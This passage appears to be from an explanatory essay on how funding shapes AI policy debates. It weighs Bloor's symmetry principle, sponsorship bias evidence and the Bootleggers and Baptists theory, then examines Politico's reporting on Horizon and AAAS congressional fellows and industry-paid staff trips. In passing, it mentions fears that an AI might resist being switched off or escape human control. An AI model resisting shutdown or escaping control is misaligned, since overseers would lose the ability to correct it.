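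The study has a weakness that matters for AI. Boykoff and Boykoff also classified 367 articles on what to do about warming, and treated it as a fault that 78% of them balanced cautious, voluntary measures against urgent, compulsory ones. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted that false balance was a problem but objected that the study had confused scientific findings with what people ought to do. That objection seems right, because science cannot settle how much a country should pay to avoid a danger, so reporters have good reason to present several answers. An earlier Inkstain post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), cited surveys in which the American public accepted the scientific consensus anyway.

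With AI, even the factual questions are in dispute. Researchers have no agreed estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can count false balance as the climate study did, and each side likes to compare itself to the climate scientists and the other to the oil lobby. Payments are easier to judge because whether somebody spent $5 million or $50 million is a matter of fact, and equal space can mislead readers about it. Boykoff and Boykoff also note in a footnote that new ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, which gives an advantage to whoever has the simpler message. A critic can mock the fear of killer robots in a few words, but explaining why a machine might resist being switched off takes several paragraphs.

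### Bloor's symmetry principle

A reporter who traces the money behind a belief is usually also suggesting why people hold it. In 1976 David Bloor, a philosopher and sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a rule for such explanations called the symmetry principle. The lecture slides *SOCI 325* quote his wording: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." He was objecting to historians and philosophers who looked for different kinds of causes depending on whether they judged a belief true or false. *A Tension in the Strong Program* (Shahryari, 2021) explains that they credited true theories to good reasons and blamed false ones on economic pressure, politics or religious prejudice.

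In *Interview with David Bloor*, Bloor told Briatte (2007) that he meant "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. Critics had taken him to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. He thought the same kinds of cause were worth considering for every belief, not that every belief had the same cause.

If a reporter suggests that a foundation's grant explains why a researcher fears AI, equal scrutiny requires the reporter to ask whether shares, fees or a job explain why an investor does not. Either person may also have formed their view by looking at what AI can do, and the reporter should consider that for both. The reporter may well find more money on one side. Andreessen (2023) plainly breaks this rule in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He attributes other people's alarm to salaries, vanity and cult membership, but presents his own confidence as the lesson of history and economics.

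Shahryari finds a tension in Bloor's wider theory. Bloor also held that reasons are social. If they are, a historian who explains true beliefs by reasons and false ones by social pressure is using the same kind of cause for both, and Bloor has no grounds to object. Reporters don't have to solve this problem, because they can ask both sides who pays them without a theory of reasons.

A more practical objection is that profit and conviction influence people differently, and that treating them alike protects those motivated by profit. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) makes this case for medicine. Researchers can give up shares in a way they can't give up their training. Company money pushes results in a predictable direction, but the desire for fame doesn't, because a scientist can become famous on either side of a question. Sponsorship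 also acts as a "megaphone" for one view across a whole field, while one person's beliefs have much less influence.

They give two examples of what happens when people forget the difference. In 2005, a Scottish judge decided that Imperial Tobacco's highly paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to the subject. The US Food and Drug Administration kept experts off its advisory panels for "intellectual conflicts of interest", but never excluded anyone for supporting a drug, and every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry.

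The objection is right about the payers. Meta saves money if a costly bill fails, while a foundation that pays for warnings out of fear may earn nothing from them. Bloor's rule allows for that finding, because it only covers where a reporter should look. The objection is weaker for the people who receive the money. A researcher whose salary depends on a donor's conviction has a financial interest in sharing it. The payment meets Bero and Grundy's own tests for a conflict, because the researcher could turn the grant down, the likely bias runs in one direction, and a foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars can also spread its views widely.

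Convictions can cause problems even when no money is involved. *Understanding “interests”* (2025), an article on conflicts in healthcare and biomedical science, reports growing evidence of this, though researchers have studied convictions less than money. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* (2024) describes a legal approach that distinguishes incentives from conflicting loyalties. The idea of conflicting loyalties fits congressional fellows, who may gain nothing from a bill and still feel loyal both to the office they work in and to the people who pay their salaries.

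### From "Y pays X" to "X is wrong"

Even a complete account of the money leaves open whether the person who took it is right. People who think otherwise are relying on an argument like this one:

1. Y pays X.
2. Y gains if people believe a certain claim.
3. X makes that claim.
4. X makes it because of the payment.
5. Claims that people make for payment are false.
6. Therefore the claim is false.

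Good reporting can establish who paid, who gains and what a speaker said. This doesn't show that the payment caused the claim, because the speaker may have been saying the same thing for years. A paid claim can also be true. Builders pay engineers to inspect bridges, and the engineers are usually right. Even if the speaker would have said anything for the money, that only means their word is not evidence for or against the claim, and the reader has to look at the other evidence.

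The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief only by where it came from. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of smoking bans. The Nazis had one, but that is no argument against such bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

But a belief's origin sometimes bears on whether it is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute has received grants from Open Philanthropy, asks in *The Genetic Fallacy* what could make a belief reliable if not the process that produced it. People who cannot check a chess computer's calculations still trust its move because they know how the program works. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that infer that a belief is probably true from the best explanation of why people hold it. Anyone who argues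 this way makes the belief's origin relevant, so a critic may answer with a different account of that origin.

The extinction statement of May 2023 listed eminent signatories but gave no argument, so readers had to infer that so many experts would not sign unless something was seriously wrong. Proof that the experts had signed for money would have weakened that inference. The same goes for an investor who asks the public to believe, because of his experience, that AI will turn out well. Funding matters much less when someone gives premises and evidence that others can check.

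### What a payment does show

Funding is a reason to check a claim more carefully, as with a company's research on its own product. Beyond that, it often shows only that funders choose people who already agree with them. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think an AI catastrophe is likely, and a foundation funds ten of those 20. All of its grantees then expect a catastrophe, compared with a fifth of the field, even though the funding changed nobody's mind. A company that hired ten of the unworried researchers would produce the opposite pattern, also without changing anyone's mind.

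Selection can still distort what the public hears, because the ten can write and testify full time while their colleagues are teaching. Bero and Grundy cite Coca-Cola, whose sponsorship shifted obesity research from nutrition towards exercise, which could happen without any false findings. Bloor explained his own school of thought partly by selection. He told Briatte that the man who appointed three young scholars at Edinburgh, who turned out to think alike, had "probably filtered out those he wanted."

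To show influence, a reporter needs evidence beyond the grant itself, such as a researcher whose views changed after the grant arrived, a grantee who lost support for changing sides, or a draft the funder edited.

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsorship can bias research. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, does not take money from drug companies. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, including Bero, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the result was more common in company-sponsored studies.

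| Result | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Findings on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

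If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did. That is a real difference, but the sponsor would still be a poor guide to the result of any one study. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any finding.

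The usual checks on a trial's methods did not explain the gap. Company studies did about as well as the rest on random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that those checks miss. Bero and Grundy suggest that this bias enters through how sponsors frame the question, run the study and report it. Some of the gap may also come from selection, since a company can choose to test products it expects to do well.

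These numbers apply best to an AI company that funds research on its own product, such as whether it is safe or puts people out of work. They are a weaker guide to foundations, which usually have no product to sell. The Cochrane review grouped all other sponsors together, so it does not show how much a foundation with strong views biases the research it funds. Nobody can run dozens of trials of whether AI causes a catastrophe and compare the results, either. The gap between results and conclusions is the most useful finding for a reporter, who can check whether a report's summary goes beyond its evidence, whoever funded it.

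### Bootleggers and Baptists

People seeking profit and people acting on conviction can also support the same rules. Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and published in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected companies to oppose costly rules and was surprised that some feared he would get rid of them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they have no legal competition on that day.

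Sixteen years later Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, added that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough on its own. He also advised looking at the details of a rule. A bootlegger wants to stop legal sales but doesn't want people to stop drinking. His favourite example was a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the change.

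Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. This fits Yandle's theory and is a reasonable suspicion about licensing. But Andreessen also used "bootlegger" for anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic." Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, whereas a university researcher gets paid whether or not Congress passes anything. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links given to support the accusation. It led to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

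Andreessen conceded that attacking motives was not enough and that the sincere believers in AI risk, whom he called "Baptists", might be right. He then argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that nobody can test the prediction of catastrophe. His investments do not refute those arguments any more than a grant refutes the arguments of the people he was answering.

The theory applies less neatly to opponents of rules. Yandle meant it to explain why people demand regulation, and a company that fights a bill to avoid the cost benefits even if its rivals face no restrictions. But if companies and investors cannot get a law passed without a moral argument, they probably have trouble blocking one without help too. An investor who would profit from having no rules benefits from allies who sincerely believe that rules would stifle open research or let China take the lead in AI. Disconnect,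 a newsletter critical of the technology industry, pointed out that a16z had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before its co-founder announced that AI would save the world.

Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, tested Yandle's theory on the deregulation of President Trump's first term in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). Different moral arguments succeeded under different administrations, but they still worked in combination with economic interests. She also observed that companies that favour less regulation in general often resist removing a particular rule. A reporter should therefore apply Yandle's test to lobbyists on either side, and to a company such as Anthropic, which sells AI and pays for campaigns to regulate it, by finding the relevant clause and working out who gains from it.

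### Six questions for a funding story

Asking the same questions about both sides' funding is the easiest of the three standards to check, because a reader needs only the published stories. The six questions below work best on a matched pair of stories, such as Politico's articles about congressional fellows paid by a foundation and about those paid by technology companies. A difference between two stories is evidence of unequal treatment only if the reporter could have found out as much about one funder as about the other.

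1. Does the story name the payer and the sum? "Billionaire-backed" and "industry-funded" do neither. Where the records give only a company's total for all its lobbying, a careful reporter explains that.
2. Does it specify the payer's gain? "Ties to the industry" is too vague. A saving under a particular clause is specific, and so is a donor's wish to see a belief become law, as long as the reporter does not pass it off as profit.
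3. Does it show an effect on policy, or only a connection? A fellow who worked in the office that wrote a bill has a connection to it. If the fellow's draft turns up in the text, that is an effect.
4. Who passes judgment? Reporters often leave the harsh words to outside critics. It matters who those critics are, whether the story says who pays them, and whether the other payer had to face critics as severe.
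5. How full is the reply? A denial in the last paragraph is less than an answer to each charge, and some charges take longer to answer than to make. A good reporter also checks whether the answer is true.
6. Does the story describe belief as a belief or as a symptom? A reporter can write that a researcher expects AI to escape human control and give the reasons, or can write that the researcher has fallen in with a doomsday movement. Investors who expect AI to make everyone richer also have reasons, and a story that explains them entirely by their shares has made the same mistake.

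## Congressional fellows paid by a foundation and by tech companies

In late 2023 Bordelon published two stories in Politico that match unusually closely. On 13 October he reported that a foundation worried about AI catastrophe was paying fellows who worked on AI in Congress. On 3 December he reported that technology companies were helping to pay for others. Both programmes placed fellows with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. Those two senators and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, were leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

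### The foundation's fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had one who came straight from OpenAI. The House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State had also taken Horizon fellows.

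Blumenthal's office mattered most to the story because he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. A RAND researcher had also been promoting licensing to congressional staff, and Raji thought it would entrench monopolies. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the Horizon fellow was helping with the plan, and Bordelon did not show that a fellow had written any part of it.

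Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a nonpartisan watchdog, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more troubled that the money went through Horizon, which looked to him like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a foundation to place foreign policy experts in Congress. Better disclosure would satisfy Skaggs, but Stretton's rule would bar the fellows from working on AI even if Horizon named its donors openly.

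Levine replied that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and that the foundation took no active part in choosing, training or placing anyone. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. When Bordelon checked the claim about screening, he found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks." Open Philanthropy also wrote there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Levine declined to say how much the foundation had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding it provided.

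Some host offices played down their fellows' work. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chip-making and research, and had since joined the permanent staff. But photographs showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices inside a closed meeting Schumer held with technology executives and researchers that September.

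Zwetsloot described the programme more fully in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade publication for charities. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, and then they and the host offices choose each other. Most earned $105,000 a year. He said that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want a specific policy outcome. One fellow had helped to run a federal programme of free Covid tests, and others had worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for fairness. Zwetsloot had good reason to choose examples unrelated to extinction, but they show that some fellows worked on the present harms that Raji wanted Congress to address.

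### The companies' fellows

The December story, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), covered the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal Science. AAAS has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, mostly with money from the government, science foundations and nonprofits. That autumn it added six "rapid response" fellows for AI, who went to Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators (Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly) and the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest.

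The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI and still advised Microsoft's chief executive. Over dinner in July, he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that the next regular class of fellows would arrive too late for the debate on AI. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, and put in a small sum of his own. He told Bordelon that he had acted entirely on his own initiative. He also said that good policy needs advice from people who build the technology, "not people that are opining on what people might be doing."

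AAAS hired quickly. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had spent 19 years at a NASA laboratory, recalls a video interview on 15 August, a job offer three days later and a flight to Washington on 30 August. Wagstaff joined Kelly's office. The appointments were public by 5 September, when *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a notice from the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump, listed the six offices. Bordelon found out who was paying the fellows.

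Horizon was one of the funders, and Zwetsloot said that it had given AAAS $150,000 in "leftover general funds," enough to employ one fellow for almost a year and a half at Horizon's usual salary. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry in a database of nonprofit finances, lists the same grant and another of $240,000 to TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, funded TechCongress's launch, but its founder told Bordelon that it now refused corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had launched, was therefore helping to fund two other fellowships, and the AAAS fellowship also took money from Google and Microsoft.

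AAAS said that the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where they worked, and Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also stressed that they had no part in those decisions. Stretton still objected, saying that most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid staff who worked on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed to the industry's long record of using its money to gain an unfair advantage. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had placed two other fellows in posts "presented by" Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought that this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

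Neither of Bordelon's stories traces a bill to a fellow, but Wagstaff's slides do. In Kelly's office, Wagstaff analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, and drew up ideas for new laws, which the senator then ranked. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Rounds introduced in July 2024. The bill, which did not pass, would have had the Commerce Department run a national campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. Wagstaff's stated reason for it was that people were already being hurt by trusting AI too much, as when lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The bill left it to consumers to be careful and required nothing of Google or Microsoft, which might raise suspicion, but there is no sign that any company asked for it.

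### The six questions applied to both stories

The two stories have the same reporter, outlet and ethics critic, and two of the same Senate offices appear in both. The table applies the six questions from the previous section to each story. The answers are this reference's own reading.

| Question | October: Horizon fellows | December: AAAS fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Payer and sum | Open Philanthropy and its donors; nearly $3 million | Five companies and their 35% share; no dollar figure for them |
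| Payer's gain | Specific but disputed: licences might protect OpenAI and Anthropic | General: "direct interests in AI regulation" |
| Effect or connection | Connection; two fellows seen at a Senate forum | Connection; fellows said to be "helping shape" the debate |
| Who passes judgment | Stretton, Skaggs, Raji, Venkatasubramanian | Stretton, Myers West; Graves on the sponsored posts |
| Reply | Long; claim about screening checked against a document | Long; interview with Mundie, no similar check |
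| Belief or symptom | Mostly symptom: "fixated," "apocalyptic" | Mundie's reasons in his own words; nothing on what the companies think of the risks |

Stretton called both arrangements a conflict of interest. In October he even described the foundation's fellows as people the AI industry was inserting into Congress. This comparison contradicts the forum readers' charge that Bordelon treated industry influence as normal.

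Their complaint is stronger on how closely he examined what each funder wanted. In October he described Open Philanthropy's fears, its grants to think tanks and the rule that might help companies close to its main donor. In December he told readers that the companies had major stakes in AI, but not what laws they favoured. He could have found out, because some of them had testified. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes IBM's chief privacy officer arguing for the company's narrower approach that May, at the same hearing where Altman asked for licensing. Readers would have learned something from knowing that IBM and OpenAI were soon paying for the same fellows while wanting different laws.

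Part of the gap exists because the foundation's network was unfamiliar. But that doesn't explain why Mundie could give his reasons at length while the October story included no reasons for fearing catastrophe.

Stretton's rule is also harder to apply evenly than it sounds. Nearly everyone who pays for a technology fellow wants something from technology policy, including the Ford Foundation, which supports both TechCongress and groups that campaign on AI's present harms. If Congress took his advice, it would lose most of its outside experts, whichever side paid them.

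### Headlines, motives and take-up

The October headline refers to a "billionaire-backed network" that "took over Washington." The December headline says tech giants fund key congressional staff and names two of the companies. Both headlines claim more than their articles support. A dozen or so fellows do not amount to a takeover of Washington, and the companies supply 35% of the programme's money rather than all of it.

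The stories differ more in how they describe motive. Bordelon wrote of Open Philanthropy's "fixation on speculative harms" and of the "ideological zeal" behind its network. He described the companies as "funneling" money and leaving "fingerprints" on the fellowship, which suggests stealth but leaves their motive as ordinary self-interest. A reader of both stories would probably conclude that the companies were greedy and the foundation was strange. Readers already know how to discount greed, so the impression of strangeness may do more damage.

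Other outlets amplified the October story. Four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) told readers of a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence." That went further than Bordelon, who had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website. Lazzaro also pointed out in the same piece that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The Daily Caller News Foundation, the nonprofit arm of a conservative site, described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing billionaire-backed." The New American, a magazine owned by the far-right John Birch Society, covered the story in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. Politico returned to the fellows in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which an anonymous biosecurity researcher called them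 "an epic infiltration."

The December story left fewer traces online. The South Korean business newspaper Asia Business Daily summarised it the next day in *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, and Portside, a left-wing email digest, sent the full text to its subscribers. What survives on the web is an unreliable measure of how much coverage there was at the time. Still, the imbalance is unsurprising. Google's desire for allies in Congress was not news, while conservative outlets had a political reason to write about Moskovitz, a large donor to Democrats, and Bankman-Fried had made effective altruism newsworthy.

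### Whether fear of extinction pushed out present harms

The most serious charge in the October story was about distraction. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic paper, makes a similar argument about public attention in general, and other researchers have tested parts of the claim.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits,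 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about catastrophe raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings. The P value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

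| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
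| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests a distraction effect, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, whatever they had read. The researchers do not seem to have wanted a result that helped the safety movement. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, Hoes announced the result by saying that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom."

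The experiments have clear limits. Participants read a few headlines once, while Congress heard the warnings for months from people it met every week. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, who can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, whereas Bordelon's critics were worried about Congress's limited time.

A philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), looked at government action and found the distraction argument largely unsupported. It noted that California's governor had signed several bills on deepfakes and that President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that governments acted on present harms, but they might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

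Blumenthal's own hearings are a closer test, since he chaired the subcommittee on privacy and technology and had a Horizon fellow. Leach studied all six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes, both present-day problems. Blumenthal spoke of superhuman AI as perhaps a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause in development, the best-known demand of the people who feared such AI, saying "I don't think it's going to happen."

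Leach thinks the hearings neglected present harms, but blames talk of AI's promise. By Leach's count, ten of the sixteen participants were from industry. They talked of curing cancer and solving climate change, and senators repeated these hopes with fewer qualifications than the executives had used. Leach is a critic of the industry, and sorting testimony into themes involves a good deal of judgement, but a critic with those views might easily have blamed the talk of extinction instead.

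The pattern was similar in state governments. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks in reports from 18 state committees on AI with those in the research literature. Of the state reports, 61% raised unfair discrimination, half raised systems that work worse for some groups than for others, and only 16% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research. As in Leach's hearings, benefits got more attention than risks of any kind. The study does not cover Congress, but state legislators had read the same newspapers since 2023, and the fear of extinction had evidently not dominated their agenda. Existential risk did not dominate the news either. It ranked fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental damage, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*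 (2025), a study of news coverage in many countries.

Heinrich, Rounds and Young joined Schumer in publishing a "roadmap" for AI policy in May 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their request for an assessment of the likelihood and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. This was far milder than asking for licensing. Heinrich, Rounds and Young had all hosted Horizon fellows, but two of them also had fellows from AAAS, so even this request can't be attributed to one funder.

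Venkatasubramanian had feared that Congress would get "one shot" at AI and waste it on the wrong danger. Wagstaff's list of what Congress enacted in 2023 and 2024 contains research programmes, pilot projects and prizes, but no licensing or other regulation of AI. The first real federal limit on what people may do with AI dealt with a present harm. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI.

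Hearings on catastrophe may still have taken some time that the civil rights groups would otherwise have had, and nobody has yet compared offices with and without safety-funded fellows. But the limited evidence so far leans against the charge and suggests that enthusiasm for AI did more than fear of it to draw attention away from present harms.

### Horizon since 2023

Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) returned to the fellows. It reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, a figure that Levine and Zwetsloot had withheld. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The fellows had gone to nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe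 the programme as a Democratic project.

The Examiner's reporter, Robert Schmad, wrote about a different policy, limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support and Nvidia opposes. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls," according to Horizon's profile. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. A Republican who is hawkish on China would have reason to introduce such a bill without an effective altruist suggesting it, so this is again evidence of a connection, not of an effect.

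Schmad quoted Stretton's 2023 complaint about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" without giving its date. He left out that Stretton said much the same about Google and Microsoft seven weeks after that complaint, and he did not mention company-funded fellows. The forum readers' charge of a double standard fits Schmad's story better than either of Bordelon's.

Horizon's more recent donors are harder to identify, although Skaggs had asked for full disclosure. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a listing drawn from tax returns, shows $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the returns do not show whose money it was.

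Founders Pledge is a charity with roots in effective altruism that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge counted this as a success, while Schmad thought it showed how a temporary placement becomes lasting influence. TechCongress has done less well, since two-thirds of its fellows want to stay in Congress but fewer than a third manage to.

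### Trips paid for by industry

Companies can also reach congressional aides by paying for them to visit. Aides must disclose these trips, so reporters can trace them more easily than fellowships. Even so, much of the detailed reporting has come from Sludge, a small news site that covers money in politics and relies on subscriptions.

David Moore (2025) found in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that aides spent part of their August recess at conferences and on tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. The programme usually didn't include watchdog groups, which might have given the other side. The following spring, *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) identified one of the sponsors as the Innovative Future Collective. A firm that raises money for Senate Democrats, including Schumer, set it up in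 December 2024. Twelve of its 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies or investors such as OpenAI and a16z. The Collective took senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where some stayed at a five-star hotel on Grosvenor Square.

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after the trip, two members of the House published a 269-page draft law that would make large developers undergo safety audits twice a year and stop states from passing new AI rules for three years.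 The trade association, which had been lobbying to override state laws, praised the draft.

Most of the text must have been written before the aides left, even though the timing looks bad, because four days is too short to write 269 pages. Shaw proved access and left readers to infer influence, as Bordelon did with the fellows. The companies' interest is clearer, because dozens of states had passed AI laws in 2025 and a ban on new ones would save the companies the cost of complying with more.

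A trip lasts three days and a fellowship lasts a year or more, so a fellow probably has far more chances to shape a bill. But a fellow works for the senator and answers to the senator's staff, while on a trip the company sets the agenda and does the talking.

### Hiring experts instead

Critics and defenders agree that the fellowships exist because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and most congressional offices have nobody who can judge a technical claim. TechCongress's founder started the programme after he had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill to him while he was a congressional aide. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that he looked forward to programmes like his being unnecessary, and Wyden's office said that better funding would reduce the need for them.

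Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) described what that might involve. Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and Horizon. The old office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a board with equal numbers from both parties. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Congress could also pay for more committee staff or expand the science team at its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019.

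Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute had told Bordelon in 2023 that fellows leave too soon for Congress to build its own knowledge. He told Transformer that the fellowships do some good, but asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. The sums are tiny compared with the federal budget. He thinks the obstacle is that voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue with them.

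## RAND's part in the Biden order and the industry lobby that followed

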